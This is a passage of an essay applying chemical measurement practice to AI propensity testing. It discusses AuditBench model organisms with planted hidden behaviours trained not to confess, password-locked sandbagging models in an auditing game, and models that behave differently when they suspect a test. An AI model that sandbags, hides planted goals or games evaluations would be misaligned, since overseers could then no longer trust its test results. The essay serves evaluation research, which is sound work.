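An evaluator can repeat a test, rescore it and vary every condition, and still get a rate that is always too low. The invented water laboratory discovered its bias only by testing a certified reference sample. For propensity, the closest equivalent is a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a known unwanted behaviour. Researchers have built dozens of them and checked how often an auditor finds that behaviour.

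### How chemists check for bias

In guidelines for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), Thompson (2002) lists four sources of reference values: certified reference materials, other reference materials, a reference method, and spiking. Certified materials are the simplest to use. *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026), a guide by Eurachem and CITAC, two networks of analytical chemists, gives an example. A laboratory measures phosphate in a water sample certified at 2.24 milligrams per litre and gets 2.31 on average. Its recovery, the measured value divided by the reference value, is 103%.

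Often nobody sells a certified material that resembles the customer's samples. The chemist can then spike a real sample, which means measuring it, adding a known amount of the substance and measuring it again:

recovery = (result after spiking − result before spiking) / amount added

In another of the guide's examples, a chemist measures 35.21 micrograms of phosphate per litre in river water, adds 30.00 micrograms per litre, and then measures 66.30. The recovery is (66.30 − 35.21) / 30.00 = 103.6%.

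That figure has a standard uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points, so the extra 3.6 is unlikely to be due to chance. The laboratory would normally divide later results by 1.036, so a reading of 50.0 becomes 48.3, unless the difference is negligible compared with its other uncertainties. Eurachem/CITAC allow this correction only if the recovery is representative of the samples the laboratory will test later. Some chemists would rather leave an unexplained bias uncorrected and report a larger uncertainty, but the resulting range is centred on the wrong value.

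The spike also has to be large enough. When the chemist adds only 10 micrograms to water that already contains about 55, the recovery is 89% with a standard uncertainty of 20 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful.

Chemists also measure blanks, which are samples without the substance, to see what the instrument reads in its absence. Eurachem's *Terminology in Analytical Measurement* (2023) cautiously describes a blank as a material in which the substance "is believed to be absent". A good blank has the same matrix as the real samples, meaning everything in them except the substance. Such blanks can be hard to get, and Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2025) has a supplement on what to do in that case.

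### Spiking the judge's workload

The transcripts sent to the judge model are the easiest part of a propensity test to spike. Suppose the judge flags 14 of the 200 bookkeeping transcripts. The evaluator mixes in 40 transcripts that people have confirmed contain a lie, and the judge now flags 50. The recovery is (50 − 14) / 40 = 90%, so the judge misses about one lie in ten. Transcripts that people have confirmed are honest serve as the blank, and the share of them that the judge flags is the false-alarm rate.

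Chemists do something similar when they add copper to an extract just before the final reading, which checks the instrument but not the extraction. Spiked transcripts likewise check only the scorer, and can't show whether the scenarios would have prompted a lie from a model inclined to lie.

The added lies must also be the kind that the tested model tells. The scorer in the blackmail test, for example, caught every direct threat but missed indirect pressure. An evaluator who spiked that test with only direct threats would have measured 100% recovery.

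### How researchers plant a behaviour

An evaluator needs a model with a known behaviour to check the whole test, including its scenarios. The largest public collection of such models is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety.

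They made each model in two stages. First they planted the behaviour by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, in one of two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictitious model showed the behaviour. When told that it was that model, it behaved as the documents described.

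At this point many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. In the second stage the researchers therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and trained the models on rewritten answers that did not reveal the behaviour. For half of the models they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and these models confessed least. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

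Sheshadri and colleagues put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring its behaviour out, and a language model scored the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. But this check is itself a propensity test, whereas Eurachem/CITAC want the value of an independent reference material to come from somewhere other than the method under evaluation. The evaluator therefore knows that a model has the behaviour, but has no independent figure for how much was added, which the recovery formula requires. The rate can be measured before and after the extra training, but 3,000 training conversations can't be converted into a rate to compare with the measured change.

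Password-locking gives a better label. The researcher trains a model to perform badly unless its input contains a certain string, then measures its performance with and without the string. The difference shows how much ability the lock hides. This works well for tasks with right answers, but it's less clear what the unlocked score would be for flattery.

### What a matching blank would be

The original model is the obvious blank, but it lacks both the model organism's planted behaviour and its extra training. If the extra training alone made a model more likely to invent a ledger entry, anyone comparing the two models would mistake that effect for part of the planted behaviour.

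A matching blank for a deceptive bookkeeping model would start from the same original model and go through the same training, with the same number of conversations in the same style, except that the assistant in them would never have a failure to hide. Training the blank to confess failures would push its deception rate below the original's, so it would no longer be a blank. The evaluator would run the test on the original, the blank and the model organism. The difference between the blank and the original would show the side effects of training, and the difference between the model organism and the blank would show the planted behaviour.

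Even this blank would probably deceive occasionally, since the original does. It is therefore more like river water before spiking than pure water, and an evaluator should not treat everything the test finds in it as a false alarm.

### An audit with innocent models in it

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest they ran at the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. In a second phase, it had 80 more and could also train the models.

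The red team trained the two sandbaggers to imitate a much weaker model unless they were given a password. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, the model called Cedar gave the right answer, 11, with its password and a plausible wrong answer, 8, without it. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities to mislead the blue team. For example, Oak, a sandbagger, overused double negatives, but so did Baobab, which wasn't sandbagging.

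The table gives the blue team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team judged one model out of five correctly. It accused all three models that weren't sandbagging and named Cedar, which was, as the only one fit to deploy. Its verdict on Oak was correct but unreliable, because it was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where it wasn't, than on the hacking puzzles, where it was. In the second phase the team got two right. It caught Cedar because training the model on a single correct answer made its scores jump. The same training sometimes raised the scores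 of innocent models, so a jump alone doesn't prove sandbagging.

Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues say. Three false alarms out of three are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 30% to 100%. The design is still the one to copy, because without the models that lacked the behaviour, a team that flagged every model would have had a perfect score.

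Earlier contests did not include benign models to test for false positives. In a 2025 contest run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Taylor and colleagues note that, unlike Marks and colleagues, they let the red team build benign models for this purpose.

### An automated auditor and 56 guilty models

Human auditors are expensive and cannot be reused once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a language model then judged whether any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

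The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. The worst of these, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have.

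These percentages come from 896 audits per tool, but the audits cover only 14 behaviours. The chat-only agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, and deference to users who are wrong in 17 of 64. As when a few scenarios are each run many times, the small number of behaviours limits how precisely the average estimates the detection rate for hidden behaviours in general. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found the others, an average of 35.5% over 14 behaviours would have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

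The 58% success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent's accusations are correct. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment couldn't show how often the agent would accuse a model without one, and a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses. The agent may also have reported real problems in Llama that nobody planted, which makes its accusations harder to judge. To validate this auditor, an evaluator would need to add matching blanks and require one verdict instead of ten guesses.

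### Does a planted behaviour respond like a natural one?

A reference material is useful only if the method responds to it as it responds to real samples. Chemists call this property commutability and formally define it by comparing two procedures. If ordinary samples give results 50% higher on procedure B than on procedure A, a commutable material does too. A material that gives the same result on both isn't commutable, and calibrating both procedures with it would bias at least one of them. Eurachem considers commutability a particular concern when a method is very sensitive to the matrix or to the physical form of the substance.

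*AuditBench* provides a partial check, because it contains the same 14 behaviours planted in different ways. For models trained on documents, with the milder training against confessions, switching from plain chat to the text-continuation tool raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 86.6%. For models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger training against confessions, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. With responses this different, the two kinds of model organism can't both match a given untreated model, and an evaluator can't tell from the experiment which of them does, if either.

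Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. Planting also leaves traces of the training data. One model was trained to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and the chat-only agent rarely noticed. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits. A model that had picked up the same favouritism by accident might not produce such users. Hidden abilities may also be easier to recover from password-locked models than from a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

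But planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. The red team in the sandbagging contest trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself that it should fail a test might do that reasoning in visible text, where an auditor could read it. The red team also chose its tasks and added oddities to defeat the auditors, which ordinary training doesn't do.

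Neither study includes a natural behaviour that the researchers already knew about, so neither can show whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to detect than natural ones. The answer probably depends on the method under test. A tool that looks for traces of fine-tuning will do better on planted behaviours, while one that reads the model's written reasoning may do worse. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use a detection rate from model organisms to correct a rate measured on an ordinary model. The results are more useful when a method fails, because there is little reason to expect a method to find subtle behaviours if it can't find an open, easily triggered one such as constant flattery.

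Evaluators could test commutability more directly, without knowing any model's true rate. They would run two different deception tests on a dozen ordinary models and several model organisms, then check whether the two tests' results are related in the same way in both groups. If the relationship differed, the organisms would be ruled out as reference materials for those tests, though a matching relationship wouldn't prove that they are realistic.

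### When the model recognises the test

Unlike lead in a laboratory sample, a language model can behave differently if something in the scenario suggests a test. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 often suspected that the situation was artificial.

Suppose a model lies in 12% of bookkeeping runs when it takes the job to be real and in 2% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in half of all runs. The measured rate is

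0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7%

Every repeat of the test contains the same clues, so every repeat will give about 7%, and the evaluator's repeatability figures will look excellent even though the rate in real firms is 12%. The test can also overstate the rate, if a model misbehaves more freely when it thinks nothing is at stake.

Oak, a model whose hidden behaviour is known, shows the mechanism. Its "password" was the layout of the text describing its tools. It performed badly on the hacking puzzles with the usual four-space indentation, and at least 10 points better with two spaces. Repeating the tests with four spaces would never have revealed this, but a ruggedness test that happened to change the indentation could have. This is a reason to vary even formatting that looks irrelevant. Oak could perform badly without understanding that it was being tested, because it only had to react to something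 the tests had in common.

An evaluator can try to estimate the bias by telling the model that the scenario is a test, to raise its suspicion. If this lowers the deception rate from 7% to 2%, and the transcripts suggest that the model was suspicious in half of the original runs, then the estimated rate without suspicion is (7 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.5 = 12%. This estimate is fragile because models don't always write down what affects their behaviour, so the transcripts may give the wrong share of suspicious runs. If the real share was 70%, the estimate becomes 19%. The calculation also assumes that a model reacts to being told about a test as it does to noticing one.

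Lowering the model's suspicion would bring the measured rate closer to the one the customer wants to know. The evaluator can make the scenario more realistic, for instance with real ledgers and a less convenient deadline. With access to the weights, the evaluator can also steer the model by altering its internal activity while it runs. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier model organism that Hua and colleagues built to recognise evaluations and then steered towards acting as if it were deployed. But Sheshadri and colleagues' own experience with steering for honesty suggests caution. If one intervention can make a model confess to faults it doesn't have, another could make it misbehave when it otherwise wouldn't. An evaluator who steers a model should therefore steer a matching blank as well, and check whether its rate of misbehaviour also rises.

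### Values fixed by an agreed method

A planted behaviour can show that a method finds some known cases, but not the true rate of any behaviour in a model where nothing has been planted. Chemists don't know the true lead content of a customer's water either, and Eurachem calls the error of any such measurement "unknowable". But chemists have reference materials with known amounts and ways of checking that these respond as ordinary samples do, and propensity testing so far has neither.

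A metrologist could reply that many accepted measurements have no true value independent of the procedure. The Rockwell hardness of steel is the result of pressing a specified tip into it with a specified load. A European toy standard concerns the lead that comes out of paint under a prescribed treatment, and a different solvent or temperature would probably give a different figure. Eurachem call these operationally defined measurands and consider them fit for comparisons and decisions if everyone strictly follows the agreed procedure. Welty and colleagues see something similar in AI benchmarks, where the pooled judgements of human raters serve as the standard, much as a metal rod once defined the metre.

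Evaluators could do the same for deception by agreeing on a set of scenarios, a scaffold, the settings, a judge model and its criteria, and defining the "deception score" as the rate that this procedure gives. Laboratories would still have to check any step that the procedure left open. Model organisms would then be used to check that a laboratory is carrying out the method properly, a more modest use that suits them better. A standard for testing leather has a check of this kind. It requires laboratories to recover at least 70% of the benzidine they add to a sample, but they don't use that figure to correct results. A deception standard could likewise require a laboratory to find the planted behaviour in a particular model organism before it tests a customer's model.

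This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it has substantial drawbacks. If the agreed judge misses indirect blackmail, indirect blackmail no longer counts. If a model behaves well because it recognises the agreed scenarios, its low score is still correct by definition. Unlike a piece of steel, a model could also be trained on the published scenarios. The company that asked how often its bookkeeping assistant will lie to real managers would get an exact and repeatable score for the agreed scenarios, and would need separate evidence that this score is related to how often the assistant lies in real use.

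## Different laboratories testing the same model

A propensity test's uncertainty budget includes a line for differences between laboratories, which can be estimated only by having several laboratories test the same model. Since late 2024, government AI institutes and two AI companies have run several joint exercises. In the first, three institutes gave one model a test of its tendency to make things up, and their scores differed by up to 9.4 points. The meaning of such a gap depends on how the organisers set up the comparison, and testing laboratories have two standard designs for this.

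### Checking a method and checking laboratories

A collaborative study measures how precise a written method is when different laboratories use it. It usually runs like this:

1. One laboratory validates the method, finds out which conditions need tight limits, and writes instructions that others can follow.
2. A coordinator recruits laboratories, by convention at least eight, and often sends them a practice sample.
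3. Each laboratory receives portions of the same materials under code numbers. The materials cover several concentrations, and some portions are hidden duplicates.
4. The laboratories follow the instructions exactly, without conferring, and report every result and every departure from the method.
5. The coordinator excludes results only under rules set in advance, then calculates the repeatability and between-laboratory variances.

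A proficiency test checks the laboratories instead. The organiser prepares a batch of samples and confirms that the portions are alike and won't change in the post. Participants treat their portion like any customer's sample, normally using their own routine method, and report by a deadline. The organiser then needs an assigned value, which may come from a known amount added to the sample, a certificate, a few expert laboratories or the participants' own results. Each laboratory gets a score:

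z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test

Suppose the assigned value for lead is 10.0 micrograms per litre and the organiser has set a standard deviation of 0.8. A laboratory that reports 9.1 scores −1.1, and one that reports 11.6 scores +2.0. By convention, an absolute score of 2 or less is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

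The organiser should preferably set the standard deviation beforehand, from an earlier collaborative study or from how accurate the results need to be. Calculating it from a few participants' results can hide an outlying laboratory, because an extreme result increases the standard deviation as well as its own distance from the mean. The five invented laboratories that found deception in 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11% of runs have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the laboratory with 11% scores only 1.7. With n laboratories, no score calculated this way can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.8 for five laboratories and 1.2 for three. If the organiser had set the standard deviation at 2 points in advance and used the median of 4% as the assigned value, the same laboratory would have scored 3.5.

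An ordinary model has no certified or known value for a propensity, so the assigned value would have to come from laboratories' results. This is risky when the laboratories share a fault. If nine laboratories used a judge model that misses indirect blackmail and a tenth had people read the transcripts, the tenth would get the worst score because its result would differ most from the others.

### The 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1

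In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in an exercise described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network wanted practice in joint testing more than new results, and it accepted that two of its three benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between good models. The institutes' experts met every week and documented their choices of settings and prompts.

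The first benchmark, GSM8K, contains math word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Even so, Singapore at first measured 89.9%, while the UK reported 94.8 ± 0.6% and the US 96.4 ± 0.5%.

The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to output parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from the text. If the limit is too low, the model gets cut off before it reaches an answer. A strict parser might reject "18 dollars" because it expects "18". After the debugging, Singapore's score was 96.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the correction added about 83 right answers without any change to the model. It also cut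 the standard deviation of the three scores from 3.4 to 0.9 points.

The network doesn't define its plus-or-minus figures, but they match the standard error of a single pass through 1,319 questions. At 94.8%, for example, √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) is 0.6 points. If the figures are standard errors, the final British and American scores are still about two standard errors apart. The real discrepancy may be a little larger, because both institutes used the same questions, so any luck in the selection of questions affected both scores equally. The two institutes that used the same worked examples finished only 0.2 points apart, so the choice of examples may explain the rest of the gap.

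The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, is closer to a propensity test. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, but the passage doesn't contain the answers to some of them. The network used these questions to test how readily the model would "hallucinate" a plausible answer. The institutes wrote different prompts to see how much the differences mattered.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
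|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The mean is 77.8, and the three scores differ from it by −0.3, −4.5 and +4.9 points. The squared differences add up to about 44.3. Dividing by 2 gives a variance of 22.2 and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. This standard deviation is more than ten times the stated uncertainties. A customer who had commissioned only the British test would have seen "± 0.4" and would not have known that another competent institute would report a score 9.4 points higher.

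The standard deviation of 4.7 points is only a rough estimate. With three laboratories, and assuming a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points. Every institute also used a different prompt, so nobody can separate the prompt's effect from the institute's. The exercise is more like a ruggedness test with one result per setting than a collaborative study.

The F1 score is also an awkward measure of hallucination. On answerable questions, it depends on how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the reference answer. On unanswerable questions, which make up about half the test, the model earns credit only by declining to answer. A model that averages 90 on the answerable half and 65 on the unanswerable half scores 77.5 overall, the same as a model that averages 65 on the answerable half and 90 on the unanswerable half. Yet the first model invents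 answers to 35% of the unanswerable questions and the second to 10%. A gap of 9.4 points in F1 could therefore reflect a large difference in hallucination or none.

### Why agreement after debugging is weaker evidence

Singapore was right to fix its test, and 96.2% is very probably a better figure for Llama than 89.9%. But the 0.9-point spread describes laboratories that have compared their work. A customer normally hires one laboratory, which has no other laboratory's results to compare with its own, so the original 3.4-point spread is a better guide to the customer's risk.

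Comparing results also helps laboratories find the errors that make their results differ, but not the errors they all share. A laboratory looks for faults when its result stands out, and it tends to stop when its result no longer does.

Suppose a model deceives in 12% of runs. Two laboratories measure 7% because their judge overlooks indirect lies, and a third measures 12%. If they read one another's transcripts, they may notice the indirect lies and settle on 12%. Or the first two may persuade the third that its criteria are too strict, and all three settle on 7%. The laboratories agree in both cases, so the customer can't tell from their agreement which discussion took place. A collaborative study avoids this by keeping the first results on record and reporting any corrections beside them.

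### Two exercises in 2025

The table shows how far the pilot and two exercises from 2025 met the conditions for a collaborative study. (The network's third exercise largely divided the work between institutes.)

| Exercise | Same item | Same method | Independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, GSM8K | Yes, though hosting could differ | Nearly | Only before the debugging |
| Pilot, SQuAD2.0 | Yes, though hosting could differ | No, prompts differed on purpose | Partly, since the experts met weekly |
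| Second joint exercise, eight languages | Yes | Yes | No, one institute ran the tests |
| Second joint exercise, Japanese and Mandarin | Yes, with small differences in hosting | Yes | Partly, two institutes ran the tests with shared settings |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Same model names, often different reasoning settings | No | Partly, they exchanged results before publication |

The second joint exercise measured how often two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, gave unacceptable responses to prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, or to jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the 699 English prompts and their translation into nine other languages, in some cases only partly. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and speakers of each language at the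 institutes then checked the judge model's classifications.

Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings to see whether the "inference environment", the hardware and software that run the model, affected the results. This was the closest the exercise came to a collaborative study. But only two laboratories tested in each language, and the upper limit on a standard deviation estimated from two results is about 32 times the estimate. Because the settings were shared, the reruns also didn't test what would happen if another institute worked from written instructions alone.

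A separate strand of the exercise tested hacking ability. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the institutes applied what they had learned from the pilot and agreed on all the prompting for this strand in advance, which saved time later. The UK ran both of the strand's main evaluations, so there was no second laboratory to compare with.

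The exercise says more about scoring. The Japanese institute compared the judge with human annotators on 400 responses from each model.

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) |
| Model 2 | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) |

The judge never rejected a response that people accepted, but it missed about half of the unacceptable responses from one model and nearly two-thirds of those from the other. If one laboratory relied on this judge and another on people, the second would report at least twice the rate of unacceptable responses from identical transcripts. These figures may understate the judge's errors, because the annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided. The Japanese institute notes this and suggests hiding both in future.

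Annotators in different countries also applied the criteria differently. When a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident, the Chinese-language annotator counted a successful attack and the English-language one didn't. The Korean institute's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law and found that one prompt no longer tested anything, because the Canadian copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* had expired. The measurand "helps the user to break the law" is therefore incomplete until the protocol specifies which country's law applies. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. The remainder is still large enough to matter to laboratories in different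 countries that hope to agree within a few points.

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for unwanted behaviour, including flattery, assistance with misuse and scheming. Both companies covered the same six models (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), but each used its own tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's most labour-intensive test, in which a Claude-based agent improvised long conversations with each model, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored about 1,250 conversations, usually without being able to tell which model it was scoring. Bowman and colleagues call the starting prompts "fairly arbitrary" and the absolute scores "not meaningful", though they think clear differences between models generally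 are meaningful. OpenAI (2025) used separate tests of whether models keep secrets, resist jailbreaks, invent facts and scheme, and it also disclaimed exact comparisons. One test replayed conversations that people had developed to make particular OpenAI models fail. Claude could do well on these simply because they weren't designed around its weaknesses.

The test items also differed. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, while OpenAI left reasoning on in most cases. This setting can change the result, as it did in OpenAI's scheming tests, where Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Laboratories should therefore record a model with reasoning on and the same model with it off as two test items.

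Anthropic judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI found that o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates. Together, these results are some evidence that o3's good behaviour doesn't depend on one company's choice of scenarios, which repeating a single test couldn't have provided. They don't show whether two laboratories would get the same rate from the same test. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, which was publishing some of its test materials at the time, point out that designing these scenarios involves an "enormous number of degrees of freedom". OpenAI thought that more standardisation would make future exchanges easier.

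### Guidance for evaluators and testing at a single host

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a guide for outside evaluators that does not cover propensity evaluations, the design of new evaluations or the interpretation of results. It therefore offers no common propensity method that laboratories could try out together, and one may not come soon. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agentic capabilities.

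Some of the network's advice would still help a collaborative study. The network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and agree on their experiments before starting. It also warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed the weights to save memory. Evaluators should therefore record the provider, the model version, the exact code version and all settings. An earlier statement of the network's views, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, recommends that evaluators report enough for others to replicate their results and include estimates of uncertainty.

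One recommendation for catching a badly served model is to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes results less independent, because an evaluator who investigates only the results that disagree with the published score will drift towards that score, much as the institutes in the pilot converged. In a collaborative study, laboratories should do this check on a practice model, not on the models they report on.

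Also in July 2026, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on sequestered data so that developers can't train on the test questions. Outside organisations can supply data and a task, or submit a model. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. At launch, the programme had three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AITE FAQ*, the tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so none of them is a propensity test.

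Sequestered scenarios would suit propensity testing well, since a developer could otherwise train a model to behave in the published ones. When NIST runs all the tests, every model gets the same laboratory effect, which makes comparisons between models fairer but leaves the size of that effect unknown. If NIST's judge scored 3 points too high, for example, every score on the leaderboard would be inflated by that amount. NIST cautions that a model's performance on its current tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks. Measuring the laboratory effect would require a second host to run the same sequestered test on the same models.

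### The smallest study worth running

Several laboratories would have to apply the same written propensity method to the same models, without conferring, to fill in the laboratory line of the uncertainty budget. The number of laboratories needed depends on how precisely the between-laboratory standard deviation must be known. The table shows which true standard deviations would be compatible with an estimate of 3 points if the laboratories' results follow a normal distribution.

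| Laboratories | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 19 points |
| 5 | 1.8 to 8.6 points |
| 8 | 2.0 to 6.1 points |
| 15 | 2.2 to 4.7 points |
| 30 | 2.4 to 4.0 points |

Eight laboratories is a reasonable minimum. With fewer, the upper limit is too high to be useful, and each laboratory beyond eight narrows the range only slightly. The network has ten members, but some places should go to private evaluators, because institutes that have worked together since 2024 may agree more closely than laboratories that have not. Eight is still a small sample. If one laboratory in ten does something seriously different, a group of eight has only a 57% chance of including at least one.

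The models should have open weights, so that the coordinator can send out identical files and every laboratory can verify them with a checksum. This is easier than bottling water, since digital copies don't vary or spoil. Each laboratory should run the files on its own hardware, so that differences in hosting count towards the result. Four coded items would be enough:

- an ordinary model;
- a model organism with a planted tendency to deceive;
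- a matching blank;
- a second copy of one of these, saved in a different format so that its checksum doesn't give it away.

The hidden copy measures repeatability in a way that a laboratory can't tidy up, because it doesn't know which two results ought to agree.

The hardest decision about the protocol is how much software the laboratories should share. If all eight run the same program, they will reproduce its faults exactly, and the study will mostly measure differences between computers. The faults behind the GSM8K discrepancy were in parsing and length limits, and a shared program would have hidden them. The protocol should therefore specify everything in words, including the text of 40 scenarios, what each tool does, the sampling settings, the length limits, the judge model and its criteria. Each laboratory would write its own code. At a rate of 7%, with 25 runs of each scenario, chance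 would contribute at most 0.8 points to a laboratory's result. The study would take 32,000 runs, about a twentieth of the number that Järviniemi and colleagues collected.

Before the main test, each laboratory would try its code on a practice model for which the coordinator had already published results, and fix any gross faults. After that, the laboratories would stop talking to one another. If one of them had a question about the protocol, the coordinator would send the answer to all eight. Every laboratory would submit its rates and complete transcripts by a deadline, before seeing anyone else's. Later corrections would appear next to the original figures, so readers could see the spread before and after debugging.

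The coordinator should register the analysis before any results arrive. The main calculation would give the between-laboratory variance for each model, separately from the repeatability variance. A second would show whether the laboratories ranked the models in the same order. The coordinator would exclude a result only for a documented departure from the protocol, and decide on exclusions before breaking the codes.

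The coordinator can also rescore all the transcripts with a single copy of the judge. If the laboratories' rates then move closer together, much of the original difference came from how they ran the judge; if they don't, it came from how they ran the models. People should also read a sample from every laboratory, without knowing which laboratory each transcript came from or how the judge scored it, to catch any fault in the judge that all the laboratories share.

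The plan also needs a pass mark. Suppose customers want to tell a model that deceives in 5% of runs from one that deceives in 15%, even when different laboratories test them. Two laboratories testing the same model should then get results within 10 points of each other at least about 95% of the time, which requires a reproducibility standard deviation of 3.6 points or less. With only eight laboratories, the estimate would have to be about 1.8 points or less to give confidence that the true figure was below 3.6. A method with an estimate of 3 points might be good enough, but showing that would take more laboratories.

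If a method passed, a ninth laboratory could verify its performance against the published repeatability and its result on the model organism, rather than validating the method from scratch. The organiser of a later proficiency test could take the standard deviation for its z-scores from the study instead of deriving it from a handful of participants.

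## Accredited laboratories that already give qualitative verdicts

Accredited laboratories already decide whether cheese contains *Listeria*, whether a product meets a security requirement and whether a particular gun fired a bullet. ISO/IEC 17025 works for these verdicts, even though an evaluator might expect it to suit a test for lead in water but not one in which someone has to judge a transcript, each verdict is a yes or a no, and the tools change every few months. However, a laboratory can be accredited for a method whose error rate nobody knows.

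### Bacteria: yes-or-no results with known samples

A food laboratory usually reports whether it found *Listeria* in a portion of food, not how many cells the portion contained. To validate a method like this, microbiologists deliberately contaminate some portions, leave others clean, and send both to several laboratories under code numbers. The organiser knows which portions contain bacteria, so it can count both misses and false alarms.

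Heavily contaminated portions are of little use for judging a method, because almost any method will find the bacteria. Microbiologists therefore include a contamination level so low that only some portions test positive. If bacterial cells are spread at random and portions contain one on average, about 37% of portions contain none. Even a perfect method would be positive on only about 63%, so the organiser has to judge a new method against that figure or against an established method. Evaluators comparing two deception tests have a similar problem, because they can't tell which test is more sensitive from scenarios in which every model lies or none does.

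In the *Listeria* data that Takeshita and Suzuki analysed, two of the ten laboratories accounted for all four misses. Random misses would cluster this much only about 4% of the time, so those two laboratories may well have been less sensitive than the rest. When a method has published figures of this kind, a laboratory that later adopts it knows what performance it has to match, and the assessor can check whether it does.

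The result still applies only to the portions tested, even when the laboratory is accredited for the method. If one in 50 portions of a batch of cheese contains *Listeria*, a laboratory that tests five portions with a perfect method will miss it 90% of the time.

### Cybersecurity: changing tools and no answer key

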